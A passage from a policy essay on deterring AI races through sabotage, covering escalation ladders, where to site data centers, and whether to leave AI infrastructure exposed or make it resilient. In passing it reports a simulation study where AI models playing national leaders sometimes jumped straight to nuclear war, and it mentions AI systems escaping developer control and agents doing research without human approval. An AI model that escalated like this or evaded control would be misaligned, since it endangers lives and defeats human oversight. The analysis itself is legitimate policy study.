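Escalation depends on whether people see a difference in kind, which may have little to do with the amount of damage. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008), in RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, define escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. By their account, the American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, but the American and Japanese governments still saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

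### How a ladder can provide a way out

Suppose one government's hackers disable a rival's data center but leave the surrounding power grid alone. If the two governments have discussed an escalation ladder, the victim can see that the attacker stopped short of the next threshold and may not want to go further. Without that shared understanding, the victim might assume that the grid is next.

A ladder also gives both sides time to reconsider. MIRI notes that starting with mild acts gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to do more. Gradual steps can also make a threat more believable, because the attacker shows its determination a little at a time. Delaney makes a similar argument about China, whose warnings Washington might otherwise dismiss. He estimates a chance of about 60% that the United States would back down if China expected to lose nearly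 all its power and sabotaged American AI development seriously enough to delay it by six months.

The target will back down only if doing so ends the sabotage. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, emphasizes Schelling's view that a threat must come with an assurance that a state that complies will not be punished anyway. Each rung therefore needs a stated demand and a promise about what the attacker will do once the target meets it.

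Lonergan also distinguishes deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from compellence, which aims to change behavior that has already begun. A government that sabotages a running project is practicing compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to reverse course in front of everyone who saw the pressure. Russian strategists tend to see deterrence as a continuum that can include some use of force, so Moscow might think it was still deterring a war when Washington thought one had started.

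Morgan and colleagues warn against taking the image of a ladder too seriously, because climbing takes effort, whereas governments often escalate without meaning to and find it harder to de-escalate. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of crossing a steep mountainside, where a fall leads towards the worst outcome at the bottom. Consistent with that image, Barnett and Scher advise avoiding large jumps in severity, telling rivals which violations will bring a response, and preparing clear ways to de-escalate.

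### Can secret sabotage send a message?

Common knowledge is hard to establish when sabotage is covert. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of realizing that someone sabotaged a failed training run, a 60% chance of then identifying the attacker, and a 50% chance of then working out which of its activities prompted the attack. The victim would get the message only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the attacker may move up a rung because it thinks the victim ignored a warning that the victim never received.

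An escalation ladder works by sending messages, so the victim must know who attacked, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence can work without attribution. One solution is for the attacker to admit the sabotage privately to the victim's government, with both governments keeping it from the public. The victim's leaders would then know what the attacker wanted, without facing public pressure to retaliate. But the attacker would be confessing to the government most likely to retaliate, so it would do this only if it cared more about being understood than about staying hidden.

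An attacker also has trouble proving in advance that it can carry out its threats. A state can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it demonstrates a way into a rival's data center, the rival will close it. Lonergan sees the same difficulty with military AI, where secrecy makes it hard to show a capability. Barnett and Scher say repeated sabotage could use up the available methods as defenses improved. If the lower rungs stopped working, missiles would be the most believable threat left.

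A government can reduce this problem by announcing which projects it would sabotage without revealing how. AI may also help it find new weaknesses as fast as its rival fixes old ones, but the rival would still have to take the government's word that new methods existed. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers among the more manageable technical tasks. Mowshowitz is not sure that preparing them would make the world safer, though he assumes the United States is already doing so in secret.

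### Would agreed rungs make sabotage routine?

Governments that agree on which acts are mild may commit them more often. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about the AI race, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, but the results suggest that covert sabotage could become a routine obstacle to AI research. Victims would then learn very little from an attack, because one meant as a serious warning would look like all the others.

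Frequent small attacks can also add up to something that neither side would have accepted at the start. Morgan and colleagues describe how the American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War was nearly insignificant at first but grew until it destroyed Japan's economy. No single attack fundamentally changed the terms of the war.

Whether a ladder reduces the total risk depends on how many more attacks it encourages. In the earlier example, each covert attack had a 4.5% chance of leading to open fighting, and ten attacks had a 37% chance. If a ladder cut the risk per attack to 1.5% but governments carried out 30 attacks instead of ten, the total would barely change, at 36%. With 40 attacks it would be 45%, which is higher than with no ladder.

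An agreement can attach conditions to each rung. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tie sabotage formally to specific national security interests, which would rule out using it to slow a commercial competitor. Governments could also limit how often they use a rung, or treat a second covert attack within a year as an open one. But covert attacks are the hardest to count, so these rules would be the easiest part of an agreement to break.

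### What if rivals rank the rungs differently?

In 1995, while NATO was bombing Bosnian Serb forces, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defense target. According to Morgan and colleagues, planners chose the missiles for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw them as a major escalation. Even allies can disagree about how escalatory a weapon is. In the same conflict, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it considered them highly escalatory, although American officers saw little political difference between bombing from an F-117 and from an F-16.

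Western writers on MAIM already rank the acts differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* places covert sabotage below open cyberattacks, while Delaney ranks cyberattacks lowest and puts unattributed physical sabotage of data centers above them. He ranks the frequent assassination of leading AI researchers next, which has no clear place among the five rungs in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Washington has also left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so American leaders could place an attack near the top of the ladder when the attacker thought it was on the third rung.

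*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds it unclear how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. It also asks whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war if armed forces relied on their work. Beijing and Washington might disagree on both questions, and either could change its answers as its military came to depend more on AI.

Regular talks would help prevent this kind of inadvertent escalation. Morgan and colleagues recommend explaining the danger to the other side, but they say that governments do not like to reveal what they most fear losing and often do not know how they would react until something happens. After decades of study, American analysts could not predict how their own government would respond to the deliberate destruction of US satellites.

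Talks could still settle some practical questions, such as whether disabling a power plant that supplies both a data center and a nearby town counts as an attack on an AI project or on the country. An answer agreed in peacetime might not hold in a crisis, but officials on both sides could appeal to it.

### The temptation to skip rungs

An essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) compared Kahn's ladder with the first months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. The ladder fitted fairly well, although a few rungs came later than Kahn expected or not at all. Many of Russia's early attempts to apply pressure failed because they did not convey enough risk or because Moscow underestimated how much risk Ukraine would accept. A state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence might be just as hard to coerce by sabotaging a training run.

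The Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that leaders are particularly likely to keep escalating when they face a threat to their existence or are losing at the current level of conflict. Both could be true of a government whose covert sabotage had failed to stop a rival's intelligence recursion.

A ladder also takes time to climb. If a government needs four months at each rung to act, see the results and negotiate, three rungs take a year. A government that thinks its rival will have superintelligence in six months can complete only one rung, and may choose the strongest act it is prepared to risk.

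Deadlines had a similar effect in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which AI models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models generally escalated through intermediate rungs and reasoned about thresholds without detailed instruction in Kahn's theory. But under deadline pressure, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes made large jumps, including straight from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war. This is only weak evidence about how human leaders would behave.

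Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable for a recursion allows enough time for a ladder only at its longer end. If a recursion took two years and rivals noticed it early, they would have time for several rungs. If it took six months, a ladder would help only if governments started using it before the recursion began, when they would have less evidence that sabotage was justified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and sabotage cannot do enough damage to a worrying project, deterrence itself may push rivals toward nuclear escalation. A ladder therefore works best when its lower rungs are effective and there is plenty of time, which is also when governments have the least reason to panic.

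### A crisis on three rungs

Suppose the United States and China have discussed an escalation ladder, and each has said that it would sabotage a large intelligence recursion. U.S. intelligence agencies then conclude that a Chinese lab has handed its research to tens of thousands of AI agents, with no people approving the results. The United States asks China privately, and China replies that the lab is doing ordinary commercial work.

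Washington begins with covert sabotage that delays the lab by about three weeks. An American envoy privately tells Chinese leaders who did it and why, and promises no further attacks for 60 days. Washington demands that people approve each new model design before the agents build it. Beijing could meet this demand by pausing the project and providing enough technical evidence to show that the agents have stopped.

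At this stage, both sides can step down quietly. The Chinese lab could present the pause as its own safety decision. Delaney suggests the same approach to let American leaders slow down without seeming to submit. Washington could end its operation and accept the same rule for American labs. If Beijing first did similar damage to an American lab, Washington could consider the two sides even and leave its offer open.

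Suppose instead that Beijing refuses, and the lab repairs the damage and puts the agents back to work. After 60 days, Washington disables the data center with a cyberattack that hurts nobody. It admits responsibility and says it will not touch China's power grid or any other data center. The demand should stay the same, because Morgan and colleagues count adopting more extreme objectives as escalation in itself. But Washington now trusts Beijing less, so it would probably want stronger proof, such as a visit by inspectors.

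Beijing can no longer give way without the public noticing. It could respond visibly by expelling American diplomats and imposing sanctions, and then join Washington in announcing that both countries were pausing fully automated AI research. Washington could make this easier by pausing first, offering to pay for the damaged equipment and not claiming victory.

If the agents resume work at another site, Washington has to decide whether to use missiles. Even if Beijing had a 40% chance of accepting the terms at the first rung and a 30% chance at the second, the crisis would reach this point 42% of the time. Washington could still stop here, accept that sabotage had failed and concentrate on protecting its own nuclear deterrent.

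Suppose it instead destroys the power station that supplies the new site, after warning the staff to leave. The demand is still that people approve the designs, and a verified pause would satisfy it. But Chinese leaders could hardly order a pause the next morning, especially with commentators like Hu Xijin calling such a strike a declaration of war. They would probably feel they had to hit back before pausing.

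The best remaining way to de-escalate would resemble the end of the fighting between Iran and the United States in June 2025. Beijing could give warning and then strike a single American base, Washington could choose not to respond, and the two could announce a ceasefire and a joint pause in automated research. American leaders would have to be willing to accept that strike without retaliating. They should decide whether they are willing before they fire the first missile, because they might have only hours to decide afterwards.

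## Would moving data centers away from cities make war less likely?

MAIM's proponents want large AI data centers built far from where people live. A rival's attack that destroyed a remote site would kill few people besides the staff, so the victim's leaders would face less public pressure to hit back hard.

Nuclear strategists call this principle city avoidance. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a nuclear war each side should aim at the other's armed forces and spare its cities. That works only if the forces are away from cities, and today's American missile silos are in thinly populated parts of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and neighboring states. But the US was never consistent about this, and for two decades 18 nuclear missile silos surrounded Tucson, Arizona.

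Distance also gives people little protection against nuclear weapons. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1979 that a Soviet attack on US missile silos alone could kill between 2 million and 20 million Americans, mostly through fallout. Moving data centers away from cities should protect people better, because an attacker could destroy a data center with conventional missiles. Their blast reaches hundreds of meters, so a few miles of open country would protect most civilians.

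### Fewer deaths, but perhaps more strikes

Moving data centers away from cities reduces the deaths from a strike, but it can also make a strike more or less likely. In June 2019, for example, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, saying they would have killed about 150 people and been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. No Americans had died, which made restraint easier, and the prospect of Iranian deaths discouraged an attack. If the Iranian targets had been empty, he might have gone ahead.

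Let a be the chance of a strike on a data center and r the chance that a strike leads to war, so that the chance of war by this route is ar. If a₁ and r₁ apply to a site near a city and a₂ and r₂ to a remote one, moving the site makes war less likely only if

a₂ / a₁ < r₁ / r₂.

Suppose a strike near a city has a 50% chance of leading to war and a strike on a remote site has a 20% chance. Moving the site then lowers the risk of war unless it makes a strike at least two and a half times as likely. If the chance of a strike rose from 2% to 3%, the chance of war would fall from 1% to 0.6%. If the chance of a strike rose to 6%, the chance of war would rise to 1.2%.

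Expected deaths could rise as well. Suppose a strike kills 500 people near a city and 20 at a remote site, while a war kills a million. With a 2% chance of a strike near a city, the expected toll is about 10,000. With a 6% chance of a strike at a remote site, it is about 12,000. Each remote strike kills 96% fewer people, but nearly all the expected deaths come from war, and the chance of war rises from about 1% to 1.2%.

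A supporter of MAIM could reply that an easier strike is a more believable threat, which would discourage bids for dominance. If remote siting raised the chance that a rival would strike a real bid from 10% to 20%, but cut the chance of a bid from 20% to 8%, the overall chance of such a strike would fall from 2% to 1.6%. But this reply doesn't cover false alarms. A government that finds strikes easier to order will also find it easier to order mistaken ones, and a harmless project has no bid to give up to avoid an attack.

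### What decides which effect is larger

Moving data centers away from cities removes the main restraint on an attacker that has held back mainly to avoid killing civilians. It matters less if the attacker mainly feared war with a nuclear power, although a government that expects milder retaliation will also be somewhat bolder. Between the United States and China, fear of war is probably a much stronger restraint than concern for civilians.

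The response would also depend on what angers the victim's leaders. Leaders who care most about casualties would respond more mildly to a strike that killed 20 people than to one that killed 500. Leaders who care most about an attack on their territory, or about losing the AI race, might respond the same way to both. Hu Xijin made no exception for remote sites when he urged China to treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war.

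Moving data centers away from cities also helps more with a small attack than a large one. A small strike is easier to present as limited, but *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the essay that presents the strike model, estimates that a delay of several years would require hitting dozens of targets. If 40 remote sites each had 50 people on duty, the attack could kill 2,000 people, not counting anyone at the radars and airfields that the attacker hit on the way. A site under construction can have thousands of workers, and the largest AI sites keep expanding for years.

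For two nuclear powers, moving data centers away from cities would probably reduce the risk that a single strike leads to war, but it would do little to reduce the risk from a campaign against a whole AI industry.

Moving data centers away from cities could also make an attack easier to interpret. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how a country could show that its retaliation would hit only data centers and spare population centers. A missile heading for an isolated campus is less likely to look like an attack on a city. However, the emptiest regions often contain nuclear forces. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, mentions a 7.2-gigawatt AI campus in Montana, a state that also has about 150 nuclear missile silos. A warning officer who saw missiles approaching Montana might reasonably fear that they were aimed at the silos. Governments that move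 data centers away from cities should therefore keep them away from missile fields too.

### Where the largest sites are

Most of the largest AI data centers are on the edges of cities. The table lists the five largest and a major Chinese site, with Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026 of the power available to their computing hardware. Distances are approximate straight-line distances to the city center.

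| Site | Location | Power for computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | In Memphis, Tennessee, 10 miles from downtown | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 12 miles from South Bend, Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Edge of Abilene, Texas, 140 miles from Fort Worth | 824 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 15 miles from Columbus, Ohio | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 20 miles from Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW |
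| Horinger (Huawei) | 20 miles from Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW |

Some of these sites may already be far enough from dense housing to limit deaths from an accurate conventional strike. Colossus 2, the largest, is the clearest exception.

The next group of very large data centers will be only slightly farther from cities. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest will be Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It is about 25 miles from Milwaukee and much closer to the smaller city of Racine. Meta's Hyperion, at 1,632 megawatts, will be in farming country about 25 miles from Monroe, Louisiana, which has fewer than 50,000 residents.

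Figures on where American data centers of all types are located seem to conflict. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5% of 4,283 data centers are in metropolitan areas or their smaller equivalents, and that the rest average 8.5 miles from the nearest urban edge. But the Modern War Institute article reports that 67% of planned facilities are in rural areas. The figures differ partly because the first covers existing data centers of every kind, most of them much smaller than an AI campus. American metropolitan areas also consist of whole counties, so a building surrounded by farmland can count as metropolitan.

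Even "rural" data centers have to be near power lines and water. Georgetown's Steers Center, which studies real estate and infrastructure, says "rural" doesn't mean remote in the traditional sense, although the nearest business district may be more than an hour away. The NYU researchers found that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centers go. Closed coal plants near cities attract data centers because the grid connections are still there.

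China's government has moved computing inland. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large data centers in China in 2023, a year into a national program called East Data, West Compute. The program encourages companies to process data from the crowded east in western regions, where land and power are cheaper. Its motive is economic, but it has some of the same effect as a policy of keeping data centers away from cities.

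Huawei's Horinger site fits this pattern only partly, since Hohhot has more than 3 million people. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's chips are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 6% of Colossus 2's total, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Alibaba has a site in Zhangbei, a county about 25 miles from the city of Zhangjiakou and 125 miles from Beijing. Little is publicly known about China's other sites. GLOBAÏA's *The Build-out* (2026), which charts Epoch's data, notes that only three of its 86 sites are Chinese, so nobody can tell from open sources whether China's AI industry is more remote than America's.

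Governments could change where data centers are located fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If a country's stock of AI chips doubled every year, chips added after today would make up seven-eighths of the total in three years, even if every old chip stayed in use. A siting rule that covered only new data centers could therefore affect most computing power within three years.

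### Training and civilian services

Developers can train models almost anywhere with enough electricity, because no customer is waiting for a response. Location matters more for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests. Putting inference near users shortens delays and can reduce the cost of moving data, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

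Moving data centers farther from users would delay a chatbot's answers only slightly. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,000 miles away takes about 16 milliseconds, plus some time in network equipment. Few people would notice this in an answer that takes several seconds. The delay matters more for robots, live speech and software that sends many requests one after another. Some countries also require companies to store data within their borders.

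In principle, a country could put training in the desert and leave civilian services near cities, so that a rival could attack the training sites without harming those services. But companies have a commercial reason to keep the two together, since a shared site lets them switch chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. Epoch notes that developers may use the same data center to experiment on, train and deploy models.

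The separation would also fail in an intelligence recursion, the case that most worries MAIM's proponents. In a recursion, vast numbers of AI agents do research, and running them is inference, which any large data center could host. A rival would also know that the government could seize chips from commercial users and give them to its leading lab. The rival would therefore have a reason to destroy civilian data centers that had no part in the project.

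Attacks on data centers already cause wider damage because the facilities have mixed uses. In early October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* stresses how deeply Yandex's services are integrated into Russian life. Moving the buildings farther from Moscow would not have changed that. Accidents can have similar effects. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia in October 2025 disrupted banking, logistics and government operations.

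Shared electricity is another problem, because an attacker may choose to hit a power plant or substation instead of a well-built data hall. If the same plant supplies a nearby town, the strike could cut off power to homes and hospitals even if the data center is far from any city. A strike on the data center alone could also disturb the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power at the same time, and grid operators had to reduce generation to keep the system in balance.

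Giving data centers their own power plants would help limit civilian harm, perhaps more than moving them another 50 miles from cities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a campus under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, that will run on its own natural gas plant, while the nearby Abilene site uses both on-site gas and the public grid. An attacker could disable the Shackelford plant without blacking out the city of Abilene.

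### Data centers on foreign soil

American companies are also building large AI sites abroad. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that President Trump's Gulf deals in May 2025 included an AI campus in the UAE, the largest outside the United States. A strike there would be an attack on Emirati territory and probably on American property, and it might ruin work that Washington considered vital to its security.

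The UAE would have the clearest right to respond in self-defense, but it might want to avoid a war over an American company's model. The United States might want to respond, but no treaty obliges it to defend the UAE. By contrast, a strike on the 840-megawatt campus Google is building in Norway could count as an armed attack on a NATO member. The other members have promised to treat such an attack as an attack on all of them, though each would decide for itself what help to give.

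A rival could easily misjudge a strike in a third country. It might see the strike as milder than one on American soil, and therefore easier to order, while Washington might see it as an attack on one of its most important assets. Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites are a poor guide to how Washington would react.

Foreign sites also give a rival options short of force. Companies from both the United States and China have invested heavily in data centers in Johor, Malaysia. The Modern War Institute article describes a direct Chinese attack there as hard to imagine but suggests that Beijing could press Malaysia to deny American companies access. A host government that switched off a data center would slow a project without killing anyone. A shutdown would be a useful alternative to a missile strike, but the ability to order one would also give the host power over American AI development.

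Brookings lists that power among the risks of building abroad, along with theft, sabotage and foreign legal demands. It warns that if training sites became concentrated overseas, the United States might take on new security commitments to defend them. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a US policy of deterring attacks on data centers. A public promise to defend foreign sites would make a misjudgment less likely, but it could also oblige the United States to fight over a data center in a country it had never agreed to protect.

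Brookings makes few firm recommendations because its paper mainly sets out questions for a nine-month research project, partly funded by Google's charitable arm. It does not oppose building data centers abroad, but it wants the United States to decide which kinds of AI work can go in which countries, and under what conditions, before companies have spent too much to leave easily. Those decisions should take account of local law, the host's relations with Washington, who operates the site and how well the host can protect it.

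Applied to MAIM, this approach favors keeping frontier training and automated research at home and using foreign sites mainly to serve customers. A rival would then gain less by attacking a site in the Gulf, and Washington would have less reason to treat an attack there as a threat to its survival. But the operator could switch those chips to research, so the rival would need some way to check how the operator was using them.

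## Is it more stable to leave data centers exposed or to make them resilient?

Moving a data center away from a city protects the city's residents but leaves the data center open to attack. MAIM's proponents, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, want data centers to stay exposed because they think rivals can restrain one another only while large AI projects remain vulnerable. They see heavy protection of a project as a sign that its owner is preparing a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller favor resilience because they think a state that can absorb an attack, or a rival's breakthrough, has less reason to strike first. The two positions draw on different parts of Cold War history.

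### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues compare exposed data centers to the vulnerability that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site near Moscow. The United States closed its site in North Dakota within months of finishing it, and withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

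Limiting a defensive weapon can make sense because a modest defense helps mainly the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds a defense that can stop 100. If the other side attacks first with everything it has, 900 warheads still get through. But if the side with the defense attacks first and destroys 90% of the enemy's warheads, it can stop all 100 that remain. The side without the defense therefore has to build more missiles to feel safe.

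A state that made its AI project impossible to sabotage would remove the restraint MAIM relies on, much as a working missile defense would have removed the fear of retaliation.

However, under the ABM Treaty the two countries left their cities exposed but could still protect their nuclear forces. They put missiles in concrete silos and hid submarines at sea, and many strategists thought this made war less likely because neither side could hope to win with a surprise attack. An AI data center resembles a city in that the threat to it is supposed to restrain its owner. It could also resemble a missile force if a country came to rely on AI to defend its networks and run its military. The analogy with the treaty works best for a project close to giving its owner a strategic monopoly and worst for the many data centers that do ordinary work.

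The treaty also bound both sides, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The United States and China have no such agreement about AI, so a government that left its data centers exposed would be hoping its rival did the same.

### What burial would cost

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could quickly protect a frontier AI project from sabotage. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data center against the most advanced missiles, so the state would have to build deep underground. They say this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site and replacing its chips as better ones appeared would be difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and the finished bunker would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

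The largest data centers now take just under two years to build, so on these figures an underground one would take roughly six to ten. If a rival's stock of chips doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold in the first four years of delay. A state that leads by only months would lose its lead while waiting for a bunker. A government in a hurry therefore has little reason to bury its main project, so burial is a poor warning sign of a sudden bid for dominance.

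Protection above ground is quicker to build but less reliable. Brookings lists reinforced construction, anti-drone jamming and air defenses, but warns that they are expensive and may not withstand repeated attacks by cheap drones or a loss of outside power. A company could instead prepare to recover from losing some buildings by storing spare transformers, keeping copies of its models elsewhere and reserving computing capacity in allied countries.

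The ABM Treaty allowed a small missile defense, which suggests a possible compromise. AI powers could accept protection that would stop terrorists or a handful of drones but not a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues already accept some protection, since they want AI companies to keep terrorists from stealing their models. The limit would be harder to set in cyberspace, where the measures that keep out criminals also hinder foreign intelligence services.

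### Riding out an attack or a breakthrough

In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and retaliate afterward. In the 1950s much of the American bomber force sat on a few bases, where a surprise attack might have destroyed it, so its crews had to be ready to take off within minutes of a warning that might be false. Submarines and missiles in hardened silos eased this problem, because a president who expected them to survive could wait to find out what was happening.

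Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in a strategy they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking its companies, data centers and suppliers. They also want it to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival's breakthrough would not leave the country helpless. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

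According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the proposals include hardening, dispersal, duplicate facilities and protection for key staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures.

The review agrees with Frelinger and Mueller that a sprint to AGI rests on too many assumptions. It assumes that the United States would get there first and benefit quickly, that rivals would not attack on the way, that the advantage would last, and that the disruption to American society would stay manageable. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being right, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

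The review also points out that Frelinger and Mueller doubt governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet their new intelligence center would have to notice dangerous applications early enough to counter them. This objection is fair for cyberweapons, which a state can develop out of sight, but weaker for missiles and drones, which need factories and test flights that satellites can see.

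An intelligence recursion would be a much harder test of resilience because, according to the review, a state that survived the first breakthrough might only postpone its defeat. Its data centers would still be standing, but their models would be far behind its rival's.

### Restraint combined with resilience

Mazarr proposes what he calls a Resilient Equilibrium, which has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.
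- The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programs, and about accidents and misuse.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- It makes its whole society, as well as its data centers, better able to withstand AI-related harm.

Mazarr considers the last part, resilience, the most important. In it he would include stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training and preparations to run essential services when some systems are down. He expects the first serious dangers to come one at a time, for example when someone designs a pathogen with AI or a system escapes its developers' control. Resilience would help with these whichever country they came from, whereas threatening Chinese data centers would do nothing about most of them.

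He concedes that promises alone would not achieve much, because the two governments trust each other too little. Under his plan, if one government broke its promise, the other side's AI industry would be hard to cripple and the other side could still retaliate. He wants each side to be able to retaliate in many different ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

The four parts of Mazarr's plan could work against one another. Chinese officials would see the United States spying harder on Chinese labs, spending heavily to stay ahead and fortifying its data centers. They might then give little weight to its promise of restraint. Mazarr also admits that a single dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could bring back the fear of sudden defeat. His plan is therefore strongest if AI advances gradually, which is also when preventive attack is least tempting.

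### Does resilience protect a racer too?

Whether resilience removes the motive for war depends on what a state protects. In the worked example of preventive attack, the trailing state had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately and a 10% chance if it waited. Attacking was worth 4 to it, and waiting was worth 1.

The leading state could prevent this attack by fortifying its AI project. If that cut the trailing state's chance of winning a war now to 20%, attacking would be worth no more than waiting. There would be no war, but the trailing state would still have a payoff of only 1 and would have to accept whatever the leader did next. Alternatively, the trailing state could protect its own nuclear forces and society well enough to keep a 45% chance of winning a later war. Waiting would then be worth 4.15, and the trailing state would have no reason to attack even if the leader's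 data centers were completely exposed.

| What a state protects | Typical measures | Its own motive to attack | Its rival's motive to attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its leading AI project | Burial, air defense, dispersed chips | Changes little | Falls once the protection works, but may rise while it is under construction |
| Its nuclear forces | Submarines, mobile launchers, separate communications | Falls, because it can afford to wait | Changes little, unless the forces also look suited to a first strike |
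| Its society | Cybersecurity, spare power equipment, medical stockpiles | Falls | Changes little |

Fortifying AI projects protects states that are racing to build advanced AI as well as those that are not, because a well-defended data center can be used for either medical research or an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues are right about this, and it is the main weakness of any strategy that treats resilience as harmless. Construction is also a dangerous period. If the trailing state learned that its chance of a successful attack would fall from 50% to 20% once the leader finished its defenses, it would have a reason to attack before then.

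Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect both its AI industry and its ability to withstand a rival's AI. Protecting that ability would calm American fears of a Chinese breakthrough. But if the United States is ahead, China's government is the one most tempted to attack, and only Chinese resilience would calm it. Washington can't build that resilience for Beijing, but it could avoid undermining it, for instance by not developing weapons that seem designed to find and destroy Chinese nuclear forces.

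Resilience also deters some attacks much better than others. Mueller, in his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, notes that if a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. Suppose stopping a project is worth 100 to the attacker. A missile strike that would bring losses of 40, from lost forces and retaliation, makes sense only if its chance of success is above 40%. A covert cyberattack that would bring losses of 1 makes sense at anything above 1%. Duplicate sites and spare parts might bring a missile strike's chance of success below 40%, but no realistic defense would bring every cyberattack's below 1%. Resilience should therefore discourage bombing well before it discourages hacking. That is still valuable, because bombing is much more likely to lead to war.

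Defenders also pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they left unprotected. Mueller expects AI companies that are not convinced of the danger to resist measures that make them less efficient, and the government has only limited influence over them. *Analytical Evaluation Report* casts doubt on the claim that Rideout would be fairly cheap, because it would have to cover so much.

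### Can a rival tell dispersal from preparation to race?

*Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout. That inference is weaker if many states harden their data centers for other reasons. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is planning a bid for dominance, and that 90% of states planning one would harden their data centers. Seeing the hardening would raise the rival's estimate to 69% if only 10% of states not planning one would do the same, but to only 27% if 60% would.

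This is a good argument for a shared norm of leaving data centers exposed, because a state that broke the norm would stand out. But the norm would require harmless states to give up protection they have ordinary reasons to want. Iran's drones gave every data center owner in the Gulf a reason to fortify, and the CNAS proposal to study how Washington might stop a Chinese AGI project gave Chinese developers one too. As more owners fortify in response to threats like these, fortification becomes weaker evidence of a bid for AI dominance.

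Some measures should alarm rivals less than others. Spare transformers and backup sites for hospital or banking software do little to help a state race. A rival would have more reason to worry if a government moved its best researchers to a single guarded site with its own power supply and stopped publishing their work. Dispersal is harder to interpret. If a company spreads its chips over many small sites, they become harder to destroy but also harder to monitor, and Arnold already thinks outsiders see too little.

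Protection can make a weapon easier to identify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, point out that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote, hardened silos to help them survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. If governments hardened only their military AI sites and left commercial ones exposed, a rival could similarly tell the two apart. That would help less with superintelligence, because a commercial lab could build it.

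Mueller argues that most resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, since they add hardly any offensive power. This is true of the measures themselves, but a rival will care more about what the protected computers are doing, and hardening gives no information about that.

### Does exposure reward whoever attacks first?

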